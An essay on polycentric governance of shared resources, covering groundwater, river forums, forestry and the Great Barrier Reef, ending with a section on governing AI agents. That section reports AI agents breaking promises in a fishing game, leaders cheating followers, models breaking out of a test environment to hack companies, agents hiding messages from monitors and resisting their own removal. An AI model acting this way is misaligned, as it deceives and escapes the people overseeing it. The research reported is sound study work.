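Basins that were larger, had more wells or had a more varied mix of users were significantly less likely to have a settlement. Variation in rainfall made no clear difference. When the number of wells is the only predictor, a basin with 604 wells has a 55 per cent chance of having a settlement, and one with 2,113 wells has a 39 per cent chance. These percentages apply only within this sample, because the researchers chose basins that had either a settlement or a crisis. When they put area, wells and mix of users into one equation, the three mattered jointly, but 48 basins were too few to show which mattered most.

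Groundwater is practically the only source of water in Borrego Valley, and the water table there had fallen by more than 100 feet in recent decades. The valley's pumpers included farms, a town's water supplier, golf courses and a state park, and the one plan they had adopted did not work. The Mojave is a similar case. Ayres and colleagues cite an estimate that its court settlement was worth at least $60 million, yet users needed two attempts over forty years to reach it. Litigation in some other basins has probably cost more than $11 million in total. A bill of that size would have been small compared with the Mojave's gain, which suggests that disagreement over who would lose was a bigger obstacle than the fees.

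These results concern the difficulty of getting users to agree, whoever governs them, because well owners are not authorities. A state agency that imposed limits on 2,113 wells would have to deal with the same owners, some of whom have lawyers. The study's second test, of 122 basins with management plans, is more relevant to the question of many centres. Ayres and colleagues calculated how many plans of average size it would take to cover each basin. A basin twice as large needed about 15 per cent more plans, and plans were also more fragmented where rainfall was uneven.

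One interpretation is that users settle for small plans when they cannot agree on a large one. If so, high bargaining costs can lead to many separate authorities, just as having many authorities can raise bargaining costs. A study that finds the two together therefore does not show that merging the authorities would save money, because the disagreements might continue inside the merged body.

Some rules are also easier to agree on than others. Ayres and colleagues suggest that users who can't agree on how to divide a basin's water might still agree on how far apart to drill wells. Where soils and crops are similar, dividing water by irrigated area may cause less argument than dividing it by past pumping, which is hard to verify.

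### Overlapping forums

Coordination costs continue after an agreement, because bodies that share a river have to keep meeting. Mewhirter, Lubell and colleagues (2017), in *Transaction Costs and the Perceived Effectiveness of Complex Institutional Systems*, surveyed participants in water forums around Tampa Bay in Florida, in the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta in California and in the Paraná delta in Argentina. Participants generally rated forums more highly if they knew the science and the other participants well, and if they took part often and in many forums. The importance of each factor varied by place. The researchers advise participants in newer systems to meet frequently to learn what the others want, and those in established systems to spend more on science. However, the ratings don't measure the costs of coordination, and people may attend a forum more because they already think well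 of it.

In their review, Baldwin and colleagues cite work by Lubell and others (2020) in which the effects of transaction costs differed among participants and levels of government. A state agency can send a salaried engineer to every forum, while a small town may have one official for all of them, and this difference also affects whose preferences prevail. Hamilton and Lubell (2019) and Hileman and Bodin (2019), also cited in the review, suggest that transaction costs may fall as participants gain experience with one another. Gallemore's model in *Transaction costs in the evolution of transnational polycentric governance* (2017) has different costs in different phases of a system's growth, so the decline may not be steady.

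A decision in one forum can also make another forum's work harder. Suppose a flood-control forum keeps a reservoir half empty over the winter to catch storm water, while a water-supply forum has promised farmers a full reservoir by spring. Both plans are sensible, but they conflict, so somebody has to renegotiate. Researchers call such side effects institutional externalities. *Institutional externalities and actor performance in polycentric governance systems* (Mewhirter, Lubell and Berardo, 2018) examined how they affect participants' ability to reach their goals. Baldwin and colleagues count it among at least two studies that found these externalities to be common.

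Conflict can spread even between forums that deal with different problems. *Conflict Contagion*, which uses surveys from Tampa Bay and the California Delta, found that people who have fought in one forum bring the same tactics to others they belong to. Lubell, Mewhirter and colleagues (2019) found more conflict in forums with large and diverse memberships, over hot-button issues, and in systems with a long history of conflict. This complicates the hope that wide representation helps a system adapt, because a diverse membership brings in more knowledge but can also make meetings harder to run.

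*Institutional Externalities and Collaborative Governance in the Cuyahoga River Watershed (CRW)* (2026) found that the side effects of participating in several forums on an Ohio river were, on balance, modestly beneficial. One likely reason is that a few central forums did most of the governing and the forums had different jobs. Like hubs, some forums helped people work together but also added to their coordination work.

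### Wider participation on two German rivers

The European Union's Water Framework Directive requires member states to bring their waters into good condition, write river-basin plans in six-year cycles and consult the public. *Disentangling Puzzles of Spatial Scales and Participation in Environmental Governance* (Newig, Schulz and Jager, 2016) uses documents and 27 interviews to compare how two German states implemented the directive.

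On the Wupper river in North Rhine-Westphalia, officials held round tables in 2008 and 2009. A regional water board then ran 25 local workshops between 2010 and 2012, with more than 100 participants. The workshops produced detailed maps and a list of over 900 measures, only nine of which the board judged impossible. If 30 people had spent a day at each workshop, the list would have taken 750 person-days of work, or less than one person-day per measure. But four years passed between the first round tables and the published timetables.

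On the Hase river in Lower Saxony, the state planned centrally and left local bodies to carry out the work voluntarily. A local group with a budget of €15,000 a year advised on the plans. Each kind of interest was supposed to send one representative, but the municipalities couldn't agree on theirs, so they sent several, and participants complained that the larger group made discussion harder. Environmental groups, which relied on volunteers, struggled to find suitable representatives. The municipalities eventually created another body to coordinate among themselves, and some of those expected to do the work said the process had added bureaucracy.

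By 2014 about a quarter of the Wupper's water bodies were in good ecological condition, twice as many as in 2008. On the Hase, only two of more than 70 water bodies were in good condition. The rivers differ too much for this comparison to show which form of governance works better, since intensive livestock farming pollutes the Hase, and the Wupper's water board, founded in 1930, can charge its members substantial fees. Newig and colleagues conclude more narrowly that having several decision-making centres helped with planning but worked less well for carrying out the plans, a stage at which the Wupper had firmer central guidance.

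The study did not measure what a faster process would have produced. Baldwin and colleagues nevertheless group it with two others on European water in which wider engagement improved legitimacy but could also bring transaction costs and delays. Juerges and others (2018), one of the two, describes a trap in which several bodies can each block a decision. The extra time may still be worthwhile if it prevents later resistance. *Can participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues, 2017) examined three cases of participation in water management and found that the most effective plans came from a well-run process with real dialogue, in which participants committed to voluntary action.

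### Hidden costs in central agencies

In the wider literature, Baldwin and colleagues found at least a dozen studies that linked polycentric governance with higher transaction costs. Other work, such as Nagendra and Ostrom (2012, 2014), suggests that costs can fall when agencies with technical expertise work with users who know local conditions and can monitor them. Most of the studies examined the costs of participation for individuals, not the total cost of the system, so they don't show whether a single authority would have had lower costs.

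Defenders of polycentric governance can fairly reply that a central ministry also has to learn what local people know and make them obey rules they did not write. These costs are hidden in salaries and inspection budgets, while the cost of meetings between delegates is easy to see. Users bear some of the costs of central control when a distant office sets the wrong limit. The low budgets of the Himalayan village councils suggest that these hidden costs can be large, unless villagers' unpaid work explains why the budgets are low.

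A single agency has costs of its own, so the cost of meetings among many authorities should not be compared with zero. The two costs may still differ, and a single agency does save on some work, such as by measuring a river once instead of ten times. Which arrangement costs more probably depends on how much local conditions vary and how much the authorities' decisions affect one another.

### When many centres are worth the expense

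Baldwin and colleagues, citing McGinnis (2005), suggest that polycentric governance may work only where the gains from acting together exceed the costs of coordinating. For a choice between many centres and one, the rule becomes

gains from better fit and learning > coordination cost with many centres − coordination cost with one.

Suppose each centre beyond the first adds $60,000 a year in better-fitting rules and useful lessons, each pair costs $10,000 a year to coordinate, and a single authority has no coordination costs. The net gain from *n* centres, in thousands of dollars, is then

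60(*n* − 1) − 10 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 = (*n* − 1)(60 − 5*n*).

Six or seven centres do best, with a net gain of $150,000. Twelve break even, and twenty lose $760,000. If the twenty coordinated through a hub instead, at $10,000 per link plus $200,000 to run it, they would gain $740,000. How centres are connected can therefore matter more than how many there are. If the single authority spent $300,000 a year learning about local conditions, avoiding that expense would also count in favour of many centres.

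To replace these invented figures with real ones, researchers would need to know the hours that staff and volunteers spend on coordination, the legal fees, and the cost of meters and inspections. They would need the same figures from comparable central agencies, including the cost to users of obeying the rules. They could measure delay from the dates when people recognized a problem, agreed on a rule and first cut their use, and well levels or harvests would help them estimate its cost. Gains from learning are the hardest to value, but researchers could record when one body copies another's rule and what it saves by not inventing its own.

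The accounts would also have to include a bad year. If many water authorities cost $1 million a year more than a single authority but save $15 million in a drought that comes once a decade, they save $5 million overall after ten years.

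## Who holds power in systems with many centres

Adding up the costs and savings for a whole basin doesn't show who pays and who benefits. An arrangement that saves $5 million over ten years may still leave some users worse off, and those who gain may be the ones who wrote the rules. Critics argue that research on polycentric governance has given too little attention to such differences in power.

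### Equal votes and unequal influence

Suppose five districts on a river council have one vote each and must decide how much to cut their water use. They prefer cuts of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. If every district can propose amendments, the council should settle on 20 per cent, because a majority prefers that to any other figure. But suppose only the district that wants 5 per cent can afford engineers to draft a plan, and the others must accept its plan or go without any cut. The plan passes unanimously, because all five prefer a 5 per cent cut to none. A researcher who looked only at the council's rules and votes would see five equal centres in agreement and miss the power of the district that drafted the plan.

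Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems*, argue that most research examines which bodies exist and how they are connected but neglects who can get their way. In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019), they define power as the "uneven capacity of different actors to influence the goals, process, and outcomes" of governance. Studies often mention power only at the end, citing a "lack of political will" to explain why a promising system failed. Researchers neglect power partly because influence is harder to observe than an organization chart, and officials may not want to discuss it.

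Morrison and colleagues distinguish three types of power. One is power by design, the formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and allocate money. Australia's federal government used this power to pass the Water Act for the Murray–Darling, and it had further leverage because the states depended on federal money.

Pragmatic power is the informal ability to influence how rules work from day to day. Brazil's river basin committees let a member represent any one sector for only two years, so that nobody can build up too much influence. Well-connected members got round this limit by arranging to represent a different sector each time a term ended. They kept other people off the committees but preserved experience the committees would otherwise have lost.

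Framing power is the ability to influence what people regard as the problem. Until the 1990s, engineers dominated the Murray–Darling's government agencies and treated the rivers' variable flow mainly as a reason to build works that stored water for irrigation. While the agencies saw the rivers this way, irrigators had little need to win an argument about wetlands.

The types of power overlap. In the 1980s, Californian agencies dominated by legal experts interpreted the state's coastal law to allow sea defences for existing buildings in imminent danger from erosion. Seawalls became the most common coastal defence there, whereas Oregon, Maine and North Carolina have at least partly banned them. Morrison and colleagues count this interpretation as framing power, but interpreting a rule also fits their definition of pragmatic power.

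A more serious difficulty is that an explanation based on power can become circular. If a researcher calls irrigators powerful because they won, their power can't explain why they won. To avoid this, the researcher would have to record each group's staff, money, votes and preferred outcome before the decision, and check whether the better-equipped groups got what they wanted more often.

### The Great Barrier Reef from 1975

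The Great Barrier Reef, off the coast of Queensland, covers an area about the size of Germany. Australia created a marine park there in the 1970s, with a federal authority to manage it. The federal government and Queensland have worked closely together since 1979. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, has provided oversight since it listed the reef as a World Heritage site in 1981. State and federal governments also added laws on coasts, water and land. In 2004 the park authority completed a new zoning plan, which won 19 awards.

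Morrison (2017), in *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef*, studied how the reef's governance regime changed over four decades. The evidence included 231 official documents, economic and employment data, observations of seven government and scientific meetings, and 32 interviews with people from industry, research institutes, environmental groups, law firms and government. Morrison found that a robust polycentric structure had developed by 2011, with arrangements to deal with threats from the sea, the land and the wider world. But at least ten types of change began to affect the regime from 2005 onwards.

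Some of these changes caused "drift", in which rules stay the same while the problem outgrows them. A mining boom in Queensland, for example, put new pressure on the coast. Others threatened "conversion", in which people redirect an existing regime towards different goals. *The Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex* (Morrison, 2017) describes how governments kept announcing new plans and funds while weakening older protections. Queensland repealed laws on coasts and river catchments in 2013, and the federal government repealed climate laws in 2014. Core funding for the agencies that looked after the reef did not keep up with their costs, while their work increased.

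Morrison and colleagues use the reef to illustrate all three types of power:

| Type of power | Example on the reef | How researchers can study it |
|---|---|---|
| By design | Federal laws and an agreement with Queensland set the main rules for conserving and using the reef. | Read laws, budgets and staffing records. |
| Pragmatic | Officials sympathetic to industry used their discretion to avoid applying rules to new threats. | Interview officials and observe their work. |
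| Framing | Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media argued that protecting the reef was holding back the economy, which built support for repealing environmental laws. | Trace the argument through speeches, documents and news reports. |

Morrison, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *Building blocks of polycentric governance*, combined the earlier evidence with 41 annual reports from the park authority to map the regime as a network. They mapped the links among 13 types of participant, eight issues and up to two decision-making venues in 1980, the 2000s and 2015. They counted 17 small patterns of links, such as two participants working together in the same venue, and compared the counts with those in 10,000 random networks.

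By 2015, participants in the same venue were working together more than chance would predict. It was also unusually common for participants in separate venues to be unconnected even though their venues dealt with closely related issues. For example, the World Heritage Committee had become involved in controlling coastal development, while an older forum of federal and Queensland ministers dealt with biodiversity. Coastal development affects biodiversity, so decisions in one venue could undermine those in the other. A researcher who measured only the links within venues might have missed this problem and concluded that coordination was excellent.

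This network is a rough measure of power. It combines all private companies into one participant, so it can't show whether one mining company had more influence than a hundred tour operators. A missing link could mean that somebody shut a group out, that talks had reached a stalemate, or that the two sides had never met.

The condition of the coral is also a poor measure of how well the regime worked. Warming seas caused the mass bleaching of 2016 and 2017, and no park authority could have prevented it. The repealed laws and inadequate budgets are better evidence, because they made it harder to control the threats that Australian governments could address.

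Even that evidence doesn't show that having many centres caused the decline. The federal and Queensland governments, which held most of the formal power, themselves repealed the laws. The federal environment minister also gained more control over the park authority in the mid-2000s. A supporter of polycentric governance could therefore blame higher governments for weakening a system that had worked well. The evidence better supports Morrison's narrower claim that the regime's growing complexity helped to hide its declining effectiveness.

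### A regime can outlast what it protects

Suppose a park authority keeps the same twenty partners and the same dollar budget for ten years, while its costs rise by 3 per cent a year. By then, the budget buys only 74 per cent of what it did at first (1/1.03¹⁰). If the number of building projects the authority must inspect has also grown by half, it can spend only about half as much on each one in real terms (0.74/1.5), even though a chart of the regime would look the same as it did at the start.

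This is a problem for studies that judge a regime by whether it lasts. A regime may keep all its committees through a drought or a change of government and still be less able to protect the resource. To measure resilience, researchers would also have to record the state of the resource and what the regime does, such as how many inspections it carries out and how often it refuses a harmful project.

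### Who gains and who loses

Community forestry provides the largest set of evidence on how people share the benefits of local management. In the global review by Hajjar and colleagues, benefit-sharing became less equitable in half of the 274 cases that reported on it. In many cases where incomes rose while access to the forest shrank, village elites received most of the forest income. Poorer people, particularly women, young people and minorities, bore the restrictions on using the forest.

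Average income can rise even when many households lose money. Suppose a village has 100 households, and a forestry programme raises the yearly income of ten of them by $800 each. The other ninety lose $50 each because they can no longer collect firewood. The village's total income rises by $3,500 a year, so a study could correctly report an increase even though nine in ten households are poorer. The review found 16 cases where the community's income increased but individual or household incomes fell, usually because people had lost access to forest products.

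The figure of one half may overstate how common growing inequality is, because researchers may be more likely to report on benefit-sharing when they notice a problem with it. If inequality grew in none of the other 369 cases, the proportion would be 21 per cent. The review also has no comparable figure for state-run forests, where villagers may have even less say over who benefits.

Evidence on polycentric governance itself is thinner. Of the 112 studies that Baldwin and colleagues examined most closely, at least seven reported that it could exclude marginalized groups, and at least four found that it could be vulnerable to manipulation for private gain. Several of the seven described how new participatory bodies in poorer countries ignored or displaced local communities and traditional leaders, particularly when donors or international charities had proposed the reform. Like the review's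 other counts, these reflect what researchers reported and don't measure how often such problems occur.

Bostic and colleagues (2020) found that California's local groundwater plans gave poor protection to people who rely on domestic wells, which are often shallower than farm wells. If a plan allows the water table to drop from 100 feet below ground to 250, a farm with a 600-foot well can keep pumping, but a household with a 200-foot well runs dry, even if the agency meets its target for the basin. Small pumpers around Los Angeles also fared worse than large ones, who often helped write the rules.

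### Central agencies and the chance to appeal

Central agencies are also open to capture, in which a group that an agency is supposed to regulate gains control over its decisions. Morrison and colleagues accept this, and in their 2017 article they describe polycentric climate governance and other forms as equally vulnerable to imbalances of power. The federal environment department's role at the reef is an example of the risk. The department approves projects on or near the reef and also oversees a water quality fund that the developers of those projects must pay into. Morrison found no evidence of corruption but regards this as a conflict of interest.

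Supporters of polycentric governance add that people who lose a decision in one centre can appeal to another. When UNESCO considered listing the Great Barrier Reef as "in danger" in 2014, it put more pressure on Australia than domestic critics could have applied alone. The government produced a long-term plan for the reef, and UNESCO decided against the listing in 2015. In Indonesia, local organizations used an international anti-deforestation programme to seek more secure land rights for Indigenous groups, according to research cited by Morrison and colleagues.

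But powerful groups can use the extra venues too. In 2016 the Australian government successfully lobbied UNESCO to remove the Great Barrier Reef from a draft report on climate change and World Heritage sites. Morrison and colleagues also found that bringing in the World Heritage Committee widened participation and gave more attention to particular issues, but weakened the system's overall ability to resolve conflicts and adapt to new problems.

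Extra centres can make capture harder if a company has to win over all of them, but easier if it needs only one. Suppose a mining company has a 30 per cent chance of capturing each agency, independently of the others. If it needs permits from three agencies, its chance of capturing all three is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. If it needs only one permit and can choose which agency to ask, its chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A single agency, at 30 per cent, is safer than letting the company choose among three, but much less safe than requiring all three permits. The extra permits give less protection if the agencies share a weakness, such as a lobby that funds the politicians who control all three.

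A right to appeal is also worth little to people who can't afford to use it. If a lawsuit costs $50,000, a family won't bring one alone over a well that costs $20,000 to replace, while a company with millions at stake can afford to try every venue. *Enabling climate action* warns that polycentric systems may entrench the power of elites unless they have ways to counterbalance it, and calls for transparency, accountability and fair procedures. Paying for poorer users' lawyers and engineers would be one practical way to counterbalance that power.

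### Comparing capture under one centre and many

To find out whether centralized or polycentric systems are easier to capture, researchers need a measure that works for both. They could compare decisions with published scientific advice. In 1989, for example, Canada's government set its Newfoundland cod limit 88 per cent above its scientists' advice. For a system with many centres, researchers could add up the separate limits and compare the total with the advice for the whole resource.

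A large gap doesn't prove capture, because a minister may sincerely want to protect jobs. Researchers would also have to record who lobbied, who gained, and whether decisions moved towards the lobbyists' position after the lobbying began. The places they compared would need similar resources and industries, since a valley with one huge mine faces more pressure than a valley of small farms. They would also have to survey both people who complained and people who never did, because court records leave out anyone who couldn't afford to sue.

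The study of Indonesia's districts comes closest to comparing local control with national control. It found more deforestation where the number of districts had grown. But it only compared provinces with more and fewer districts, and it did not examine whether villagers who lost their forest had anywhere to appeal.

Evidence from Brazil's river basins suggests that the number of centres may matter less than who has influence within them. Research summarized by Morrison and colleagues found that technical experts in the dry north-east used their control of climate forecasts to promote cautious water management that favoured healthy ecosystems. In the wetter south-east, hydropower companies dominated decisions, to the disadvantage of other water users. Both regions belonged to the same decentralized system, although the difference in rainfall may explain some of the contrast. Baldwin and colleagues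 found at least two studies that discussed how polycentric governance might prevent capture by aligning different groups' interests. A comparison including regions like these could test whether that happens mainly where the weaker groups have their own experts.

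## Whether AI agents meet the conditions for self-governance

Village councils, water districts and river committees are made up of people who must live with their own decisions. Several researchers now propose similar institutions for AI agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent as a language model plus software that lets it plan a step, carry it out, observe the result and repeat.

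The proposals mix governance by agents, in which agents make and enforce rules for one another, with governance of agents, in which human organizations such as companies, regulators and outside testers make and enforce the rules. The farmers on a Nepali canal both use the water and write the rules, so their record supports governance by agents only if agents resemble farmers in the ways that made self-government work. Governance of agents keeps people in charge, so evidence about human authorities that share a river applies to it more easily.

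### What agents could overuse

AI agents can overuse some shared resources, much as pumpers deplete an aquifer. When many agents run on the same chips, each extra job delays the others, and agents that query a free website thousands of times an hour can make it too slow for everybody. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse of a shared energy supply by groups of agents as a coordination failure. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, also counts data and models as shared resources. Copying a dataset leaves it intact, but storing, documenting and maintaining it take money and labour that can run short.

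Human attention is even scarcer. Suppose a company's staff can check 200 agent requests a day, enough for twenty agents submitting 10 each. If each agent submits 30, the staff can check only a third of the 600 requests, but every agent's operator still gains by submitting more. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can saturate human oversight in this way.

Trust in a marketplace can also be depleted. OpenClaw is software for running agents, and its users can download new abilities, called skills, from a public registry. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) reports an attack that involved 1,184 malicious skills. Each malicious skill gives users a reason to avoid honest publishers too.

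It is easier to restrict access to computing capacity than to a fishery, or to attention and trust. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who doesn't pay, so overuse is mainly a problem among people who already have access, such as departments that share a cluster. A price or a quota for each account may solve it without any collective decision by agents.

Some of the worst harms from AI agents do not involve a shared resource. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reports. Meta disclosed a similar break-in the next month, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Break-ins have no safe level that agents could divide among themselves, as pumpers can divide an aquifer's safe yield. Cooperation can itself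 be dangerous, because agents that coordinate well could also hide messages from human monitors, one of the failures that Reid and colleagues examine.

### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

Garrido-Merchán argues that most writing on AI governance assumes either private ownership or state regulation, and proposes a third option in which the communities that produce and depend on AI resources govern them together. The article adapts Ostrom's eight principles to these resources. Monitoring, for example, becomes the ability to audit where data came from, how a model behaves and how much energy it uses. Its examples include data cooperatives and openly licensed models. The proposal is about people governing AI resources, so it barely addresses agents that make their own choices.

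In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) considers firms in which people and AI agents both make decisions. Harré calls Ostrom's principles "alignment operators", meaning institutional mechanisms that make cooperation more likely by changing how the parties interact. The idea is to align an organization through its rules as well as the training of each agent.

Ruan studies agents that meet on the open internet and have no common operator. Ruan considered Ostrom's framework but preferred one by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, which offers a more systematic list of the institutions a society needs. The agents and services around OpenClaw had at most 19 per cent of the list's 64 functions, and almost no active governance. How much that percentage matters depends on whether a society of agents needs all 64, which nobody has shown. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a constitution with a separation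 of powers for agents that belong to different owners. Its laws would run automatically as programs on a blockchain, but the paper has not yet reported a completed evaluation.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, which correspond roughly to ways of governing a river.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Closest arrangement for a river |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organization controls every agent. | Centralized governance |
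| Federated | Several organizations run agents under agreed rules. | Polycentric governance |
| Open | Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. | Fragmented governance, unless the operators coordinate and share rules |

Reid and colleagues call the open tier "polycentric" and expect any governance there to emerge from many sources. If polycentric governance requires shared overarching rules, the term fits the federated tier better. The difference matters because the Los Angeles water users had a state court that could bind all of them, and the open tier has no equivalent.

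### Simulated fisheries

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each agent takes 11 instead, the stock at the start of the month falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth month.

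A run succeeded if the resource lasted twelve months. Piatti and colleagues also tested a pasture and a polluted river with the same mathematics, which gave 15 runs for each model. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 (53.3 per cent), and most models failed every time. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a greedy newcomer joined an established group, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

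Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models and let the agents write laws as short computer programs. Software tried each law on a copy of the lake and showed the agents its effects, and the law took effect if a majority voted for it. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out if its catch and savings could not cover that. A group succeeded if it lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving, although a law could remove members.

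| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage comes from 40 runs. The gain on the plentiful lake was statistically significant before correction for six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211). Laws made almost no difference to success in the two shortages, which are the better tests of resilience.

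Rehm then tried three changes on the smallest lake. A treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, much as Colorado River water made restraint easier around Los Angeles. Giving the agents more time to reason also raised it to 27.5 per cent, but the group had removed members in every one of those successes. Letting one agent pass laws alone led to 6 successes in 40 (15 per cent), compared with 1 under majority rule. This gives some support to central authority in a crisis, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.062).

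In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), by contrast, four equal agents kept a shared pool of money near its maximum, but the pool collapsed sooner and more often as power became more unequal. A single rule-maker may therefore help or harm, depending on what else its power lets it take.

### Promises and punishments

In experiments that Ostrom and colleagues published in 1994, groups of people achieved 37 per cent of the possible gains when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100 per cent with repeated discussion and self-imposed sanctions. *AgentCity* cites these figures and a 2025 replication by Dante, in which language-model agents reached 100 per cent with agreements backed by sanctions but failed with communication alone.

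Communication was more effective in other experiments. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), models including GPT-4o and o1-preview never cooperated when they couldn't send messages and coordinated perfectly when they could. But agents can break their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish, then took five after calculating that the lake could sustain the catch. Communication may be enough when agents only need to agree on a plan, but insufficient when one of them gains by breaking it.

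Sanctions can also backfire. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish others after seeing how much each had contributed to a common fund. Contributions fell slightly, and generous agents received more punishment. One possible reason Dante's result differed is that Dante's agents agreed on a rule before anyone enforced it, as successful irrigators usually do.

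### Thirty agents and their leaders

These experiments put all agents in one group, so they test community management. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), agents can form several groups, each with a leader. The model gives a reason, other than local knowledge or redundancy, for having many centres.

An agent on its own pays a fee of 1 each round. Members of a group split one fee equally, but each follower also loses 0.6 for giving up control. A follower in a pair therefore loses 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, more than it would alone, while a follower in a group of three loses about 0.93, so groups need at least three members.

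The upper limit comes from the leader's temptation to cheat. A leader can take 0.4 a round from a follower for five rounds, after which the follower leaves and everyone else's share of the fee goes up. Each round has a 99 per cent chance of leading to another. In a group of seven, the leader's expected gain and loss are

gain = 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) ≈ 1.96

loss = (1/6 − 1/7) × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.26.

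Cheating is not worthwhile in a group of seven, but it becomes worthwhile in a group of eight, where the loss falls to about 1.70 because one departure matters less. If groups can have no more than seven members, thirty agents need at least five groups.

The researchers then ran ten simulations with thirty agents each, all using the model GPT-6 Luna. Every simulation produced several centres at some point, and 117 of the 200 periods had at least two groups of three to seven members. But the groups were unstable. They grew as large as 14 members, their leaders cheated, followers left, and new groups formed.

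Leaders kept 92 per cent of the gains from cooperation when the agents started out separate. When all thirty started in one group, leaders took 104 per cent, which left followers worse off than if they had stayed alone. Under the model's assumptions, a follower who left was gone for good, but in the simulations leaders could replace followers or win them back. The freedom to leave therefore protected followers only weakly, and they had no court to turn to. Because agents could always leave, the experiment did not test a lasting central authority.

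### Identity, membership and repeated dealings

West Basin's pumpers could not shed a bad reputation, because their wells could not move and the court had a list of the owners. An operator of AI agents can delete one and start another under a new name. Suppose cheating earns $50 and the group catches and bans half of all cheats. If a ban costs $200 in lost business, the expected penalty is $100, so cheating loses money on average. If the operator can return under a new name for $5, the expected penalty falls to $2.50 and cheating becomes profitable.

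A $200 deposit, forfeited for cheating, would restore the deterrent. Registration could also tie each agent to an accountable owner, but Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that still need work. Even a permanent name can mislead, because an operator may replace the model behind it. Access tokens can let an intruder act under another agent's name, and a leak at Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million of them, according to Ruan.

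Clear membership mattered in the groundwater basins because a fixed group had to share the cuts. Operators can copy AI agents at will. If ten operators have one agent each and divide computing time equally among agents, an operator who starts 90 more agents will get 91 per cent of the computing time. Allocating shares to operators instead would prevent this, provided one operator can't pose as several.

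Farmers on a canal also need one another's help every season, but many AI agents never meet again after a task, and some keep no memory of earlier dealings. Experimenters make up for this by giving agents a record of past rounds, and a company could do the same for its own agents. Agents that meet as strangers on the internet would need a shared record they all trusted.

Repeated dealings restrain an agent only if losing a partner leaves it worse off. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave the leaders' decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, which chose to start cheating in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol cheated, its written explanations stressed that new followers would arrive, while Luna's stressed higher fees. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choices, but they are consistent with the weakness in the model.

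### Monitoring and sanctions

Irrigators can often see when a neighbour takes too much water, and communities with monitors who answered to the users tended to do better. AI agents could be easier to monitor, since software can log every action and other agents can read the logs continuously. This works best when one organization runs the whole system, because companies may refuse to share their logs with competitors. A monitoring agent may also miss the same things as the agents it watches if they all use the same model.

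Punishment is harder to reproduce among AI agents. A farmer who loses a turn at the water may lose part of a harvest, but removal restrains an agent only if its training or instructions lead it to avoid removal, and a short instruction can change that. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the smallest lake. When their instructions included a sentence about duty to the community, 91 per cent of the votes accepted removal, compared with 2.5 per cent when the sentence was about self-interest.

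It would be safer to punish the operator, who can lose money or access to a service. Designers can create an effective sanction this way, but it works by restraining a person, as a fine on a water company does. Agents could still detect breaches and recommend penalties.

### A say in the rules

Participation helped in the resource cases because users knew local conditions and were more willing to obey rules they had helped write. Agents may well supply useful knowledge, such as the hours when a service slows down. It is much less certain that voting on rules makes them more likely to comply, and an operator could swing a vote by rewriting the instructions of many agents at once.

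Their votes also depend heavily on presentation. Rehm showed agents versions of the same law that differed in when they removed a member. When removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, 8 per cent of votes favoured the law. When removal came later and the preview showed no victim, 55 per cent did, although two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons. Showing voters the program itself did not close the gap. Whoever prepares the ballot could therefore influence the result considerably by how they frame the law.

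People affected by the agents also need a say. An assembly of shopping agents could agree on rules that suit all its members but make a website unusable for human customers. Its vote would leave out those customers, just as the upstream district's vote left out people in the valley below.

### Copies and independent judgment

Backups and parallel trials help only if the centres don't all fail for the same reason. The agents in each GovSim group lacked this independence by design, since *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each group as five instances of one model. Suppose three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time. A majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), but 10 per cent of the time if they are copies that always err together, however many copies there are.

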